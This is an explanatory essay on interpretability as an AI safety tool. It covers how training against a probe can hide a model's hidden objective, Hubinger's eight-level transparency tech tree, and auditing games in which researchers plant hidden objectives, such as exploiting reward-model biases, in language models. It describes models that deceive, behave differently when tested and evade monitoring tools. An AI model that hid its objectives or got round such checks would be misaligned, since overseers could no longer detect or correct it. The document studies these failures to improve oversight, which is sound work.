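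Interpretability may also do harm, because it can give researchers a false sense of understanding and its discoveries can make models more capable. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a technique for reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. The technique could in principle help people monitor a model, but a very similar method has made models run faster. Charbel-Raphaël also quotes a well-known warning about putting interpretability tools in the loss function: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

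In the comments, alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to judging basic science by its foreseeable uses, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. The two main charges against interpretability are that it can increase capabilities and that training against a tool teaches a model to trick the tool. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that both seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, so a critic who accepts them should object to most alignment research. A later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, argues that to dismiss the whole field, a critic has to show that it would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender needs only one reasonably likely route to success.

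Ryan Greenblatt gave the critique qualified support. He thought bottom-up research, which starts from neurons and circuits and builds towards an account of the whole model, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full explanation might run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, and a model built from it should perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original compute. By that standard, he guessed that a well-known study of curve detectors in an image classifier had explained well under 10% of what the detectors do. He was more hopeful about top-down methods, which would include most probes.

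The steering vector that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is a clear counterexample to the claim that other methods do better. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but rose to roughly 8% under steering. The tests alone were therefore misleading. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and required none of the 200,000 pages.

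Another objection is that an audit may change nothing even if the tool works. In the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Shah argued that auditing "does not have a great story for wins". A safe model would have been safe without the audit, and if the model is dangerous, its developers hold it back and a less careful company releases a similar one. In that second case, the audit helps only if it convinces other people or gives them enough time to solve the problem. Shah added a year later that this understated the value of auditing. A company that knows its rival audits models thoroughly has less reason to fear a reckless release by that rival, and so less reason to race. Another commenter thought a company with a large lead could fail an audit and still have time to try again.

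By 2025 Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, had lowered his expectations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether or not they use interpretability. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be confident that there is none.

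A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part, which would leave out any deception in the rest. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Another worry was that a model might consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, each harmless when read alone, that together have effects nobody foresaw.

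Nanda still wants people to work on interpretability, as one of several imperfect defences, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring of written reasoning. He thinks advocates of interpretability have held other methods to a standard of reliability that interpretability doesn't meet either. A commenter who works on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model has bad aims) largely agreed, but added that developers may need to do more than detect deception. They may also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or to safely use a model they already know is deceptive. Evidence from activations doesn't obviously help with either.

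His team at Google DeepMind has accordingly given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then find a measurable task on today's models that tracks the goal, and try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind says it learned the need for this from sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and got them to rebuild activations more accurately, but could not say what the improvement was good for. It had predicted that probes built from their features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but in tests they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert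 to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

The team still considers ambitious research one bet among several, but critics think the change will crowd it out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than methods that use only a model's text, so if both compete on the same practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it led to understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the same complaint, arguing that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how his theory would change the world.

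It seems that interpretability can help with particular safety tasks now, but that nobody should currently accept it as the only evidence that a model is safe. This makes it more important to know how far to trust a given reading, which depends heavily on how the developers used the tool before they reported the result.

### Five uses in order of pressure

People discussing Nanda's list in 2022 disagreed most about whether to use an interpretability tool during training. Nanda preferred to audit finished models and expected optimisation pressure to break the tool. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented, so one that hides its deception in its outputs might still be easy to read from the inside. If sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he said, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that escaped their tools. One commenter replied that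 the right comparison was five-year-olds reading his mind, since a powerful model might be far cleverer than its auditors. Others wanted to use the tool during training because it might steer the process away from deceptive models early, while they were still too unsophisticated to evade it.

Nanda's argument depends on there being no feedback from the tool. As soon as developers change or select models according to the tool's output, the training process gets that feedback, even if the model has no information about the tool. The table orders five uses of the tool by how much feedback they provide.

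| Use | What developers do with the reading | How often it shapes the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading only | Record it in an assessment, or use it to interpret a test | Never |
| Choosing among checkpoints | Keep the saved copy with the cleanest reading | Once, among models that already exist |
| Retraining until the report is clean | Change the data or method after each alarm and train again | Once per attempt |
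| Reward | Subtract it from the score of each output | Every time training scores an output |
| Direct gradient | Add it to the loss and compute how each weight affects it | At every step, separately for each weight |

The order is only a rough guide. A hundred rounds of retraining could put more pressure on a tool than brief training with a very small penalty in the reward.

An example with invented figures shows what the pressure does to a clean report. Suppose that 10% of the models a company trains in a certain way have a hidden objective. The company's tool catches 75% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the tool misses 25 of them. It also gives a clean report to 855 of the 900 harmless ones. So 880 models get a clean report, and 25 of those have a hidden objective, which is about 2.8%. A clean report has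 reduced the probability from 10% to 2.8%. The general formula is

P(hidden | clean) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Here p is the probability of a hidden objective before the test, m is the chance that a model with a hidden objective gets a clean report, and c is the chance that a harmless model gets one. A clean report is informative because m, at 0.25, is much smaller than c, at 0.95. Optimisation pressure tends to reduce the difference between m and c.

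Reading a model without training on the result puts little pressure on the tool. The 2.8% figure is correct if the developers take one model, run the tool once and report the result. The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 also put little pressure on the tool, because they were measuring the model's behaviour and did not change its weights. The pressure would begin if a company kept adjusting its training until the rate under steering fell from 8% to zero.

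**Choosing among checkpoints.** Suppose the company saves ten copies of a model during training and releases one with a clean report. If all ten have the hidden objective and the tool has a separate 25% chance of missing it in each, the chance that at least one copy looks clean is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If the model is harmless, at least one copy is almost certain to look clean. With m = 0.94 and c = 1, the clean report lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 9.5%. This is close to a worst case because copies from one training run resemble each other. The tool will often miss the objective in all of them or in none, and then the probability after a clean report stays near 2.8%. Selection can find a model that the tool misreads only if ordinary training happened to produce one.

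**Retraining until the report is clean.** Many people would call this auditing, and it is what Olah's mulligan amounts to in practice. In the example, the tool flags 120 of the 1,000 models, and 75 of those have a hidden objective. The mulligan works if the company discards the 120 and the replacements are independent of them. Each new model then starts with a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and a clean report again reduces this to 2.8%.

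Training runs are rarely that independent. Charlie Steiner pointed out in reply to Shah that a developer who fails an audit and tries again without understanding what went wrong is likely to get the same result. Suppose the company's recipe determines whether the model has the hidden objective, and the company repeats that recipe with a different random starting point. The first alarm raised the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 75/120, or 62.5%. A clean report on the second attempt lowers it only to about 30%, three times what it was before anyone used the tool.

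More often, developers change something between attempts. They remove some transcripts, alter the instructions or add examples of good behaviour, and keep the change that gets rid of the alarm. Some changes will remove the objective and others will only hide it from the tool, as could happen with the gold coins. If every change only hides it, all 1,000 models end up with clean reports and 100 of them still have a hidden objective. The pressure comes from the developers' decision about when to stop, even though no gradient passed through the tool and the model may never have learned that the tool exists.

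Someone outside the company sees only the last report. If they assumed the tool had played no part in training, they would estimate the risk at 2.8%, but in this case it is 10%. So they should ask how many models failed before this one passed, and what the company changed each time.

**Reward.** When the reading is part of the reward, training uses it on every output it scores, possibly millions of times. But the pressure is somewhat indirect. Suppose the coding agent writes several reports on a task, and a deception probe lowers the reward for those with high readings. Training then makes the other reports more likely, and these may be honest or may be false in a style that the probe scores as honest. The reward compares one text with another, so it doesn't directly train the agent to represent the same text differently. The agent's representations can still change, because every update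 alters the weights.

If the loss includes a penalty based on the probe's reading, gradient descent optimizes directly against the probe. It can lower the reading on a particular false report while the agent goes on writing the same report word for word. Because it adjusts billions of weights at every step, it can find changes that researchers adjusting the data by hand would be very unlikely to find. This use therefore requires a tool that is robust to training. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether anyone should train the most capable models this way.

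With enough pressure of either kind, every model may end up with a clean report whatever its objective. Then m and c are both 1, and the formula gives

P(hidden | clean) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 10%

The report now leaves the probability unchanged. Training may still have done some good. If it removed the objective from 60 of the 100 models and hid it in the other 40, the true figure is 4%. If it hid the objective in all 100, the figure is still 10%. All 1,000 reports are clean in both cases, so the company would need a test that it had not used in training to find out which had happened.

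## Stating how strong the claim is: eight levels from best case to worst case

After running a deception probe over the coding agent's reports, the company could publish "Our probe found no deception in these reports." It might prefer to publish "This agent is not deceptive." The probe's result supports the first claim but is far from enough to support the second, which a hurried reader could take to mean the same thing.

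*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which Hubinger posted on 17 June 2022, sorts such claims into eight levels. The levels differ in how much of the model a claim covers and in how the tool relates to training. In a strategy game, a tech tree shows which inventions a player needs before others become available, and Hubinger's tree does the same for interpretability. He presents it as a personal picture of the difficulties and expects it to be wrong in places.

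### One part of the model, or all of it

Best-case transparency means understanding a piece of a model that researchers choose, so they can start with whatever is easiest to understand. Worst-case transparency means settling whether a property holds anywhere in the model. The property may be in the part researchers understand least, so they have to examine that part too.

Hubinger's example is a neuron that detects cats. A researcher can ask about one neuron, say number 10 in layer 8, or about all of them:

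best case: is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10)
worst case: ∃n: is_cat_detector(n)

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so the worst-case line asks whether any neuron n detects cats. One example is enough for a yes. A no is a claim about every neuron, which logicians write with the symbol ∀, "for every":

∀n: not is_cat_detector(n)

Most claims needed for alignment are negative in this way. Developers want to know that no part of the model is dangerous, and evidence that one part is safe does little to establish that.

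"For every" can also range over inputs. "The agent never opens a forbidden file" is a claim about every prompt the agent might receive, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Researchers would recognise some of Hubinger's worst-case properties if they saw them inside the model, but can't trigger them with any input they know how to construct. Deception is the main example, since a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate.

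A footnote in the post links the distinction to the arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to sort statements about whole numbers by their quantifiers (∃ and ∀). The bottom class, called Σ⁰₀ or Π⁰₀, contains statements a computer can settle with a finite check, such as "17 is prime". Putting ∃ in front of such a statement, so that the search may have no end, gives Σ⁰₁, and putting ∀ in front gives Π⁰₁. Alternating the two gives higher classes, such as Σ⁰₂, which contains statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …". Hubinger matches best-case properties to the bottom class and worst-case properties to all the classes above it.

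This works better as a comparison than as a theorem. The bottom class allows quantifiers with a finite limit, and a network has a finite number of neurons. Its possible inputs are also finite, because it can take only so many tokens at once. So "does any neuron detect cats?" is technically in the bottom class too, as long as a computer can check a single neuron. In practice, nobody can work through 10⁵⁰ prompts, and for many properties, including deception, nobody has written down how to check for them.

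### Inspecting a model, following its training, and training on the tool

The tree's other axis concerns training. Inspection transparency means understanding a model by examining it after training. Training process transparency means understanding when and why the model's features arose. Robust-to-training transparency comes from tools that stay accurate even if developers train the model directly on their output.

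Hubinger defines robustness in words, so any formula for it is an interpretation. Here is one. Let T(M) be the tool's reading of a model M and P(M) the truth, with each equal to 1 if the model has the unwanted property and 0 if it doesn't. The tool is accurate on ordinary models if

T(M) = P(M) for models M that minimise L_task

and it is robust to training if

T(M) = P(M) also for models M that minimise L_task + λT(M)

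As before, L_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets how much the tool's reading counts. In practice the reading would be a score that can take any value between 0 and 1, because gradient descent works by small changes.

The definition doesn't specify λ, so a tool might withstand a small penalty and fail under a large one. It also doesn't specify how long the training lasts, or whether the tool's reading enters through the loss or through a reward. Anyone who calls a tool robust should therefore state how much pressure, and what kind, it withstood.

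A robust tool only has to avoid reading 0 on a model that still has the property (and reading 1 on a model that doesn't, which is less worrying). Robustness doesn't guarantee that training will remove the property. If the agent can't do its job without the property, the reading may correctly stay at 1 until training ends.

A tool's robustness also depends on which property it is meant to detect. In the earlier toy example, where the activation vector was (2, 2) when the model was pursuing gold coins and (0, 0) otherwise, training could circumvent a probe that read only the first entry. Suppose the tool reads |h₁| + |h₂| instead. The sum is zero only if both entries are zero, so training can't bring it to zero on every input without erasing the distinction from that vector. The tool is therefore robust for the best-case property "this vector distinguishes the two situations", but it may not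 be for the worst-case property "the model pursues gold coins", because attention heads in later layers might fetch the same information from another token.

Training-enforced transparency sounds similar but asks for less. According to *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, it lets developers enforce only that their tools work at all, while robust-to-training transparency lets them enforce a particular result. A school that deducts marks for illegible handwriting makes essays easier to read without telling the pupils what to write. In the same way, developers could train on

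L_task + μU(M)

where U measures how hard the model is to read, for instance by how many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and μ sets how much this counts. A readable model that pursues gold coins gets the same penalty as an equally readable one that doesn't. The developers would still have to look inside to find out which they had.

Hubinger mostly leaves aside the option of choosing a more readable architecture, which he considers important but doesn't expect to be enough.

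### The eight levels

For each level, the table gives the question, an example claim about the coding agent, and the levels that have to come first.

| Level | Question | Example of a claim | Needs first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Best-case inspection | Can we understand individual components? | "This attention head copies expected outputs from the answer file into the code." | None |
| 2. Best-case training process | Can we understand how training produced them? | "The head began copying when the agent trained on this batch of transcripts." | 1 |
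| 3. Best-case robust to training | Do our tools survive being part of training? | "We trained until the tool found no copying by this head, and the head no longer copies." | 2 |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Can we check whether something is anywhere in the model? | "If the agent isn't evading our tools, no part of it searches for ways to cheat the tests." | 1 |
| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Can we understand how such properties develop? | "Such a search appeared halfway through training, and this reward caused it." | 2 and 4 |
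| 6. Worst-case robust to training, non-deceptive models | Can we reliably stop a model from thinking in a certain way? | "We trained until the tool found no such search anywhere, and there is none." | 3 and 5 |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Can we detect deception as it develops? | "We would have seen the agent become deceptive, even if it had tried to hide this." | 5 |
| 8. Worst-case robust to training, deceptive models | Can we train deception away? | "The agent was deceptive, and we trained it until it no longer was." | 6 and 7 |

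The last column lists conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. Some follow from the definitions, since a tool that works on every model, including those that try to evade it, must also work on models that don't. Others are Hubinger's predictions about how research will go.

At level 1, success would mean reliably understanding most of the important pieces of most trained models. Researchers could leave some circuits unexplained and wouldn't have to understand the model as a whole. Hubinger thought in 2022 that scale was the only new obstacle. Enough people using existing methods might manage it for a few very important models, but doing it quickly for any model would take a lot of automation.

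Level 2 extends this understanding to the training run. Researchers would understand most of the main gradient descent updates and intermediate models, and could explain which features of the data or the loss shaped the components. This requires level 1 because explaining how a component changed requires understanding it at some point in training. The best example available was the attention heads that learn to continue a repeated pattern. These heads form suddenly, and Hubinger suggested looking for similar changes behind more complex behaviour, such as continuing a pattern when its two occurrences are in different languages.

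Level 3 is the first to require robustness to training. Success means that, for most best-case properties, developers can train a model to look as if it has the property and get a model that really does. Hubinger saw essentially no progress on this in 2022. He put it after level 2 because he thinks the best protection against Goodhart's law is to understand each change as gradient descent makes it. Researchers who know why an update changed a weight can tell whether it improved the model or exploited a flaw in the tool.

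He proposed a small experiment to start with. Some attention heads copy: when they attend to a token, they make the same token more likely to come next. A common way to score this uses a table of how attending to each token changes each token's score. The eigenvalues of the table are the factors by which it stretches those vectors whose direction it doesn't change. If we call them r₁, r₂ and so on, then

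copying score = (r₁ + r₂ + …) / (|r₁| + |r₂| + …)

A head that only copies has positive numbers on the diagonal of its table and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are those positive numbers, so its score is 1. A head that swaps two tokens, promoting each when it attends to the other, has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and a score of 0. Hubinger proposed training a small model until all its heads count as copying heads by this measure, then checking whether it really relies on copying.

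It might not, as this head shows:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in A's score | +2 | +5 |
| Change in B's score | 0 | +1 |

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But when the head attends to B, it mostly promotes A. A penalty on low copying scores would not discourage this head, and if promoting A after B helps with the task, training could well produce such a head.

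A more ambitious early goal was to definitely remove a feature that all models otherwise learn, by training on some interpretability measure. The pattern-continuing heads might be one such feature.

Level 4 covers the whole model but requires no robustness to training. For any model that ordinary training would produce and that isn't trying to evade the tools, researchers could reliably determine whether it contains a given structure, such as knowledge of some fact or an internal search for the best way to reach a goal. Ideally, they could also tell how far ahead the search looks. They could restrict the architecture to make this easier, provided the resulting models were still competitive.

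Researchers could reach level 4 in two ways. They could extend level 1 piece by piece until they understood the whole model, and then look for the property directly. Or they could go through level 3, using robust tools to train a model that is transparent everywhere. Hubinger thinks the second route will be easier and expects people to take it, although level 4 doesn't strictly require level 3. He also thinks researchers can make progress on level 4 before solving the lower levels, for example through auditing games.

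At level 5, researchers would be able to explain how such properties developed, so they could watch good or bad goals take shape during training. They still couldn't safely use the tools to fix what they found, because using the tools in training might stop them from working.

Tools at levels 4 and 5 are guaranteed to be accurate only if the model isn't deceptive, and they can't establish whether it is. The company could have a perfect level 4 tool, get a clean report on its agent, and still not know whether to trust the report. A claim at these levels should therefore come with separate evidence that the model isn't deceptive, such as evidence that it is too weak to understand how its developers are training it.

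Levels 7 and 8 drop the condition. Level 7 would let developers detect deception but not remove it, while at level 8 they could get any sort of model they knew how to ask for. Hubinger thinks both are extremely difficult, mainly because a deceptive model is a cleverer opponent than gradient descent.

Hubinger also suggests placing familiar things on the tree, such as human-readable computer code or a company. Programmers can explain almost any line of a well-written program, yet they release programs with faults that nobody finds for years, so they do well at level 1 and much less well at level 4. In a company, a manager can find out what any one employee does, but would struggle to promise that nobody is stealing. If the company gave bonuses to departments with clean audits, it would also need the equivalent of robustness to training, which is audits that stay reliable when departments are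 rewarded for passing them.

### Why level 6 is the tipping point

Hubinger says that at level 6 he begins to believe solving alignment is "solidly within reach". At that level, developers could choose a property of the whole model, train until their tools detected it, and trust the result, as long as the model never became deceptive during training. They could correct problems that they could only detect at levels 4 and 5. They might also be able to prevent deception by training the model to lack something that deception requires.

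Level 6 needs a tool that withstands gradient descent, but the tool need not withstand a model's own attempts to evade it. Hubinger had already relied on this difference in the comments on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A reader worried that training on a check for acceptable behaviour would only make bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, he argued, the problem is ordinary overfitting, in which training picks up the quirks of a measure instead of what the measure is for. He thought this problem was solvable, but that was a hope, and the copying score shows how easily a measure can have such a quirk.

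Even with a perfect level 6 tool, developers would still have to decide what to check for. Suppose the company trains its coding agent until the tool correctly shows that no part of it searches for ways to cheat the tests. The agent might now be searching for ways to please the user, which the developers would miss if they hadn't checked for it. They need what Hubinger calls a training goal, a description of how the model they want should work inside.

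Hubinger expects a good training goal to be easier to find than the interpretability tools, because people have already described several kinds of model that seem quite safe. One is a direct translator, which answers questions by putting what it knows into terms people understand. Another simulates alignment research. A third imitates HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A developer would still have to turn one of these descriptions of what a model should do into properties that a tool can check.

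A reader asked whether level 8 was harder than necessary, since developers could prevent deception instead of undoing it. Hubinger agreed that level 6 should be enough, so his plan doesn't depend on reaching level 8, the highest on the tree.

### Objections to the tree

One commenter on the post found the names "best case" and "worst case" confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability. Those names are clearer about coverage, but Hubinger's make it easier to remember that the problem may be in the part that isn't covered.

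The same commenter disputed the arrows between levels, arguing that partial interpretability might help a little with the comprehensive kind, but mostly not with the hard parts, which would need a fundamentally different approach. In the commenter's view, researchers should first learn to find natural boundaries inside a network, around chunks that affect the rest only through some limited channel. They could then rule out all other interactions between a chunk and the rest, which a claim about the whole model requires. They would also need to reliably match the network's internal structures to the things in the world they represent.

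This criticism is partly right, because ten thousand well-explained attention heads don't support a claim about the whole model if nobody can establish limits on what the unexplained ones might be doing. But researchers would presumably learn to recognise such a boundary by studying individual parts first, so the proposal still needs level 1.

The commenter also expected that understanding the training process would do little to make tools robust to it. In the toy example, someone following the training would see the first entry of the vector fall to zero, the second stay at 2, and the later layers begin to rely on the second. They would know that training had circumvented the probe, but knowing this wouldn't repair it, and finding a better probe might take a quite different idea. A tool might also withstand training without anyone understanding a single update. Researchers can test whether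 it does by training against the tool and then checking the model by some other method. So the arrow from level 2 to level 3 is best read as a prediction about what reliable success will require, and a well-designed experiment at level 3 can count as evidence even though nobody has solved level 2.

Hubinger didn't defend the arrows in his reply. He said he would be very happy if the post led people to say it was wrong, and he encouraged them to build their own trees. The post treats each level as either solved or unsolved, but Hubinger says there that he expects researchers to solve parts of different levels in a jumbled order. He claims only that progress on lower levels should speed up progress on the levels that depend on them.

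Another commenter asked why the tree has no level for inspecting a finished model that may be deceptive, since three relations to training and three degrees of generality (best case, worst case for non-deceptive models, worst case for deceptive ones) should give nine levels. Hubinger says in the post that inspecting such a model is probably as hard as level 7, because the only realistic way to understand a deceptive model may be to understand how it was trained. If developers could always see a model planning to evade them during training, the model could never succeed. The commenter replied that this shows only that following the training would be enough, not that it is the only way, and thought the tree was brittle because it rested on such an intuition.

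The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because outside auditors rarely have the checkpoints or training data. If they claim that a finished model isn't deceptive, the tree doesn't cover their claim. The safest course is to demand evidence as strong as for level 7 until somebody shows that inspecting a finished model is easier.

Someone else asked whether automation could turn partial understanding into complete understanding. A helper model could learn to imitate researchers using their tools, and developers could then run it over the entire network. This might lead directly from level 1 to level 4. It works if all parts of the network are about equally hard to interpret and people only lack the time. If some parts are much harder than any that people have explained, the helper would have no examples to learn from for the parts where it was most needed.

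The tree also doesn't specify which models a claim covers. One reader guessed that researchers could reach level 6 quickly if they restricted themselves to small classifiers for handwritten digits. That might not help with language models, let alone with the architectures in use five years later. A tool could lose a level when its developers moved to a larger model or a new training method, so a claim that it has reached level 4 means little without a list of the models it was tested on.

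### Placing a claim on the tree

To judge how strong a claim is, a reader can start with the sentence that the result supports. The claim is best case if that sentence is about a named component, a direction or a set of transcripts, and worst case if it uses "no", "any" or "anywhere" about the whole model. The reader can then check whether the researchers examined a finished model, compared checkpoints, or trained on the tool's reading and checked the result by another method. For a worst-case claim, it also matters whether the evidence would hold up if the model were trying to evade the tool.

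*Telling FIBS*, the 2026 paper by Hollinsworth and colleagues, uses a probe to tell false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. The researchers applied the probe to finished models and to particular statements, so the result is evidence only at level 1. It is easy to place the result higher, because telling these denials apart sounds like detecting deception in the whole model. Even at level 1 the evidence is incomplete, because a probe can detect lies without anyone understanding how the model produces them.

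*Crosscoding Through Time* follows how linguistic representations emerge and consolidate during a language model's training. This belongs at level 2, since it concerns how particular features develop. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists the paper in its entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. The entry covers a research programme that aims to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and to intervene before a model becomes deceptive, and the survey gives the programme's target as the worst case. Predicting every dangerous capability would take at least level 5, and being listed under that programme doesn't raise a paper about linguistic features to that level.

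*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) is harder to place. Finding out whether a model knows something it won't say is a level 4 problem, and the models in the paper aren't deceptive in Hubinger's sense, since they keep secrets only because they were trained to. If a technique extracts a planted secret, it has correctly detected hidden knowledge in that case. Level 4 also requires the technique to be right when it detects nothing, including about secrets that nobody planted. The paper is best described as progress on the part of level 4 that a single example can demonstrate.

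None of these three results shows how the tool would perform after training against it, so none belongs at level 3 or level 6.

Research plans need the same care as results. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model while it is training, flag deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and train against the flags. It plans to build an estimator of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to be "adversarially robust", meaning that it stays accurate when something tries to fool it. If the method could remove deception that had already arisen, it would be level 8. If it only stopped deception from developing, it might need no more than level 6. ARC is describing what its methods would achieve if they worked as hoped, so the plan doesn't yet support a claim about any model.

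ARC's question, "How often will this model cause a catastrophe?", also fits the tree imperfectly, because its answer is a rate, whereas Hubinger's worst-case questions are about whether something exists at all. A rate may be more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But a low rate doesn't show that the model contains nothing dangerous, and an agent that would cause one catastrophe in a billion tasks could still cause several if people gave it several billion tasks.

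Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses "intentional design" to mean guiding training by understanding what a model is learning. It stresses that this doesn't mean writing networks by hand or building in human rules of thumb. The understanding alone is a level 2 aim. Using it to steer training puts pressure on the tools and therefore requires level 3, or level 6 if the company wants to rule something out across the whole model. Goodfire's very early example is work on reducing hallucinations, or made-up false statements. People can check for fewer hallucinations by reading the model's answers, but the method could pass that test even if training had ruined the tool. To claim level 3, the company would also have to show that the tool still read the model correctly after training.

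## Checking whether something is present anywhere in a model

To reach level 4, a tool has to be right when it reports that something is absent. Researchers can test this by having one person hide a fault in a model and another look for it, as Olah's team did with image classifiers. Hubinger's *Automating Auditing* (2021) adapts this auditing game to language models.

The game has three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave, such as completing text as an average person on the internet would. An attacker modifies a model to break the specification as badly as they can while trying to avoid the auditor's notice. The auditor can examine the modified model's internals, but doesn't get its training data, the original model or any hint about the modification. The auditor describes what is wrong, and the judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

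Hubinger would let the auditor run the model on any input, because he wants evidence that interpretability tools add something to ordinary testing. The attacker then has to plant a fault that testing is unlikely to trigger. If this is too hard, the rules could limit the auditor to text from Reddit, so that the attacker only needs a fault that appears on other kinds of text.

Scoring takes judgement, as one of Hubinger's imagined games shows. The attacker trains a model after trying to remove every mention of transformer-based language models from its training data. The auditor notices that the model does badly on Wikipedia's page about machine learning. Through further questions, the auditor finds that the model doesn't recognise the word "transformer" but can describe BERT, a well-known transformer model. The auditor's report contradicts the attacker's account, but the judge scores it highly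 because the attacker made a mistake and the auditor described the model correctly.

Hubinger thinks the game pushes people towards worst-case transparency, because the auditor can't choose which part of the model to explain. But a win shows only that the auditor found this fault, and the model could contain others that neither player knows about.

### A model with a hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on one game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. The audited model's hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where people wouldn't want it. A reward model is a second network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and reinforcement learning can use its predictions as the reward.

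*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how developers planted this objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, like a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Others could hurt people, like an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Because they left out the other five, a model that acts on those too has probably learned the objective and not just 47 separate habits.

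Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams audited the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. People can do such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this audit to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

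Bricken and colleagues found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about Oxford, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. If so, it would be little help to an auditor who doesn't have the training data.

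Their own tool, a natural language autoencoder, needs no such documents. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under audit. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training the pair minimises the average squared error:

L = E[‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²]

A description that leaves out much of the information in h increases the error. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, and these descriptions often get details wrong. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be right.

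Agents with this tool found the hidden objective without any training data, which agents could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions along the response, and saw that some mentioned known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

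The tool worked because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attached it to the right layer, just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained another version two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who had only that version would have found some of the biases but missed what connected them. This seriously limits checks for whether something is present anywhere in a model, since an auditor of a new model won't know in advance which layer to read.

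### Comparing tools on many models

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general, so AuditBench contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include constantly flattering the user and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned from transcripts that show the behaviour and half from documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalises confessions.

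An agent investigates each model by chatting with it and, in most runs, using one extra tool, either black-box or white-box. In the best black-box tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, such as passages of raw text for the audited model to continue. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later added another kind of tool in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each model describe its own behaviour. They can attach the same adapter to other models built from the same original model.

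| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| The best white-box tool | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| A second model that writes openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| A second model that sets up user messages for the audited model to write | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
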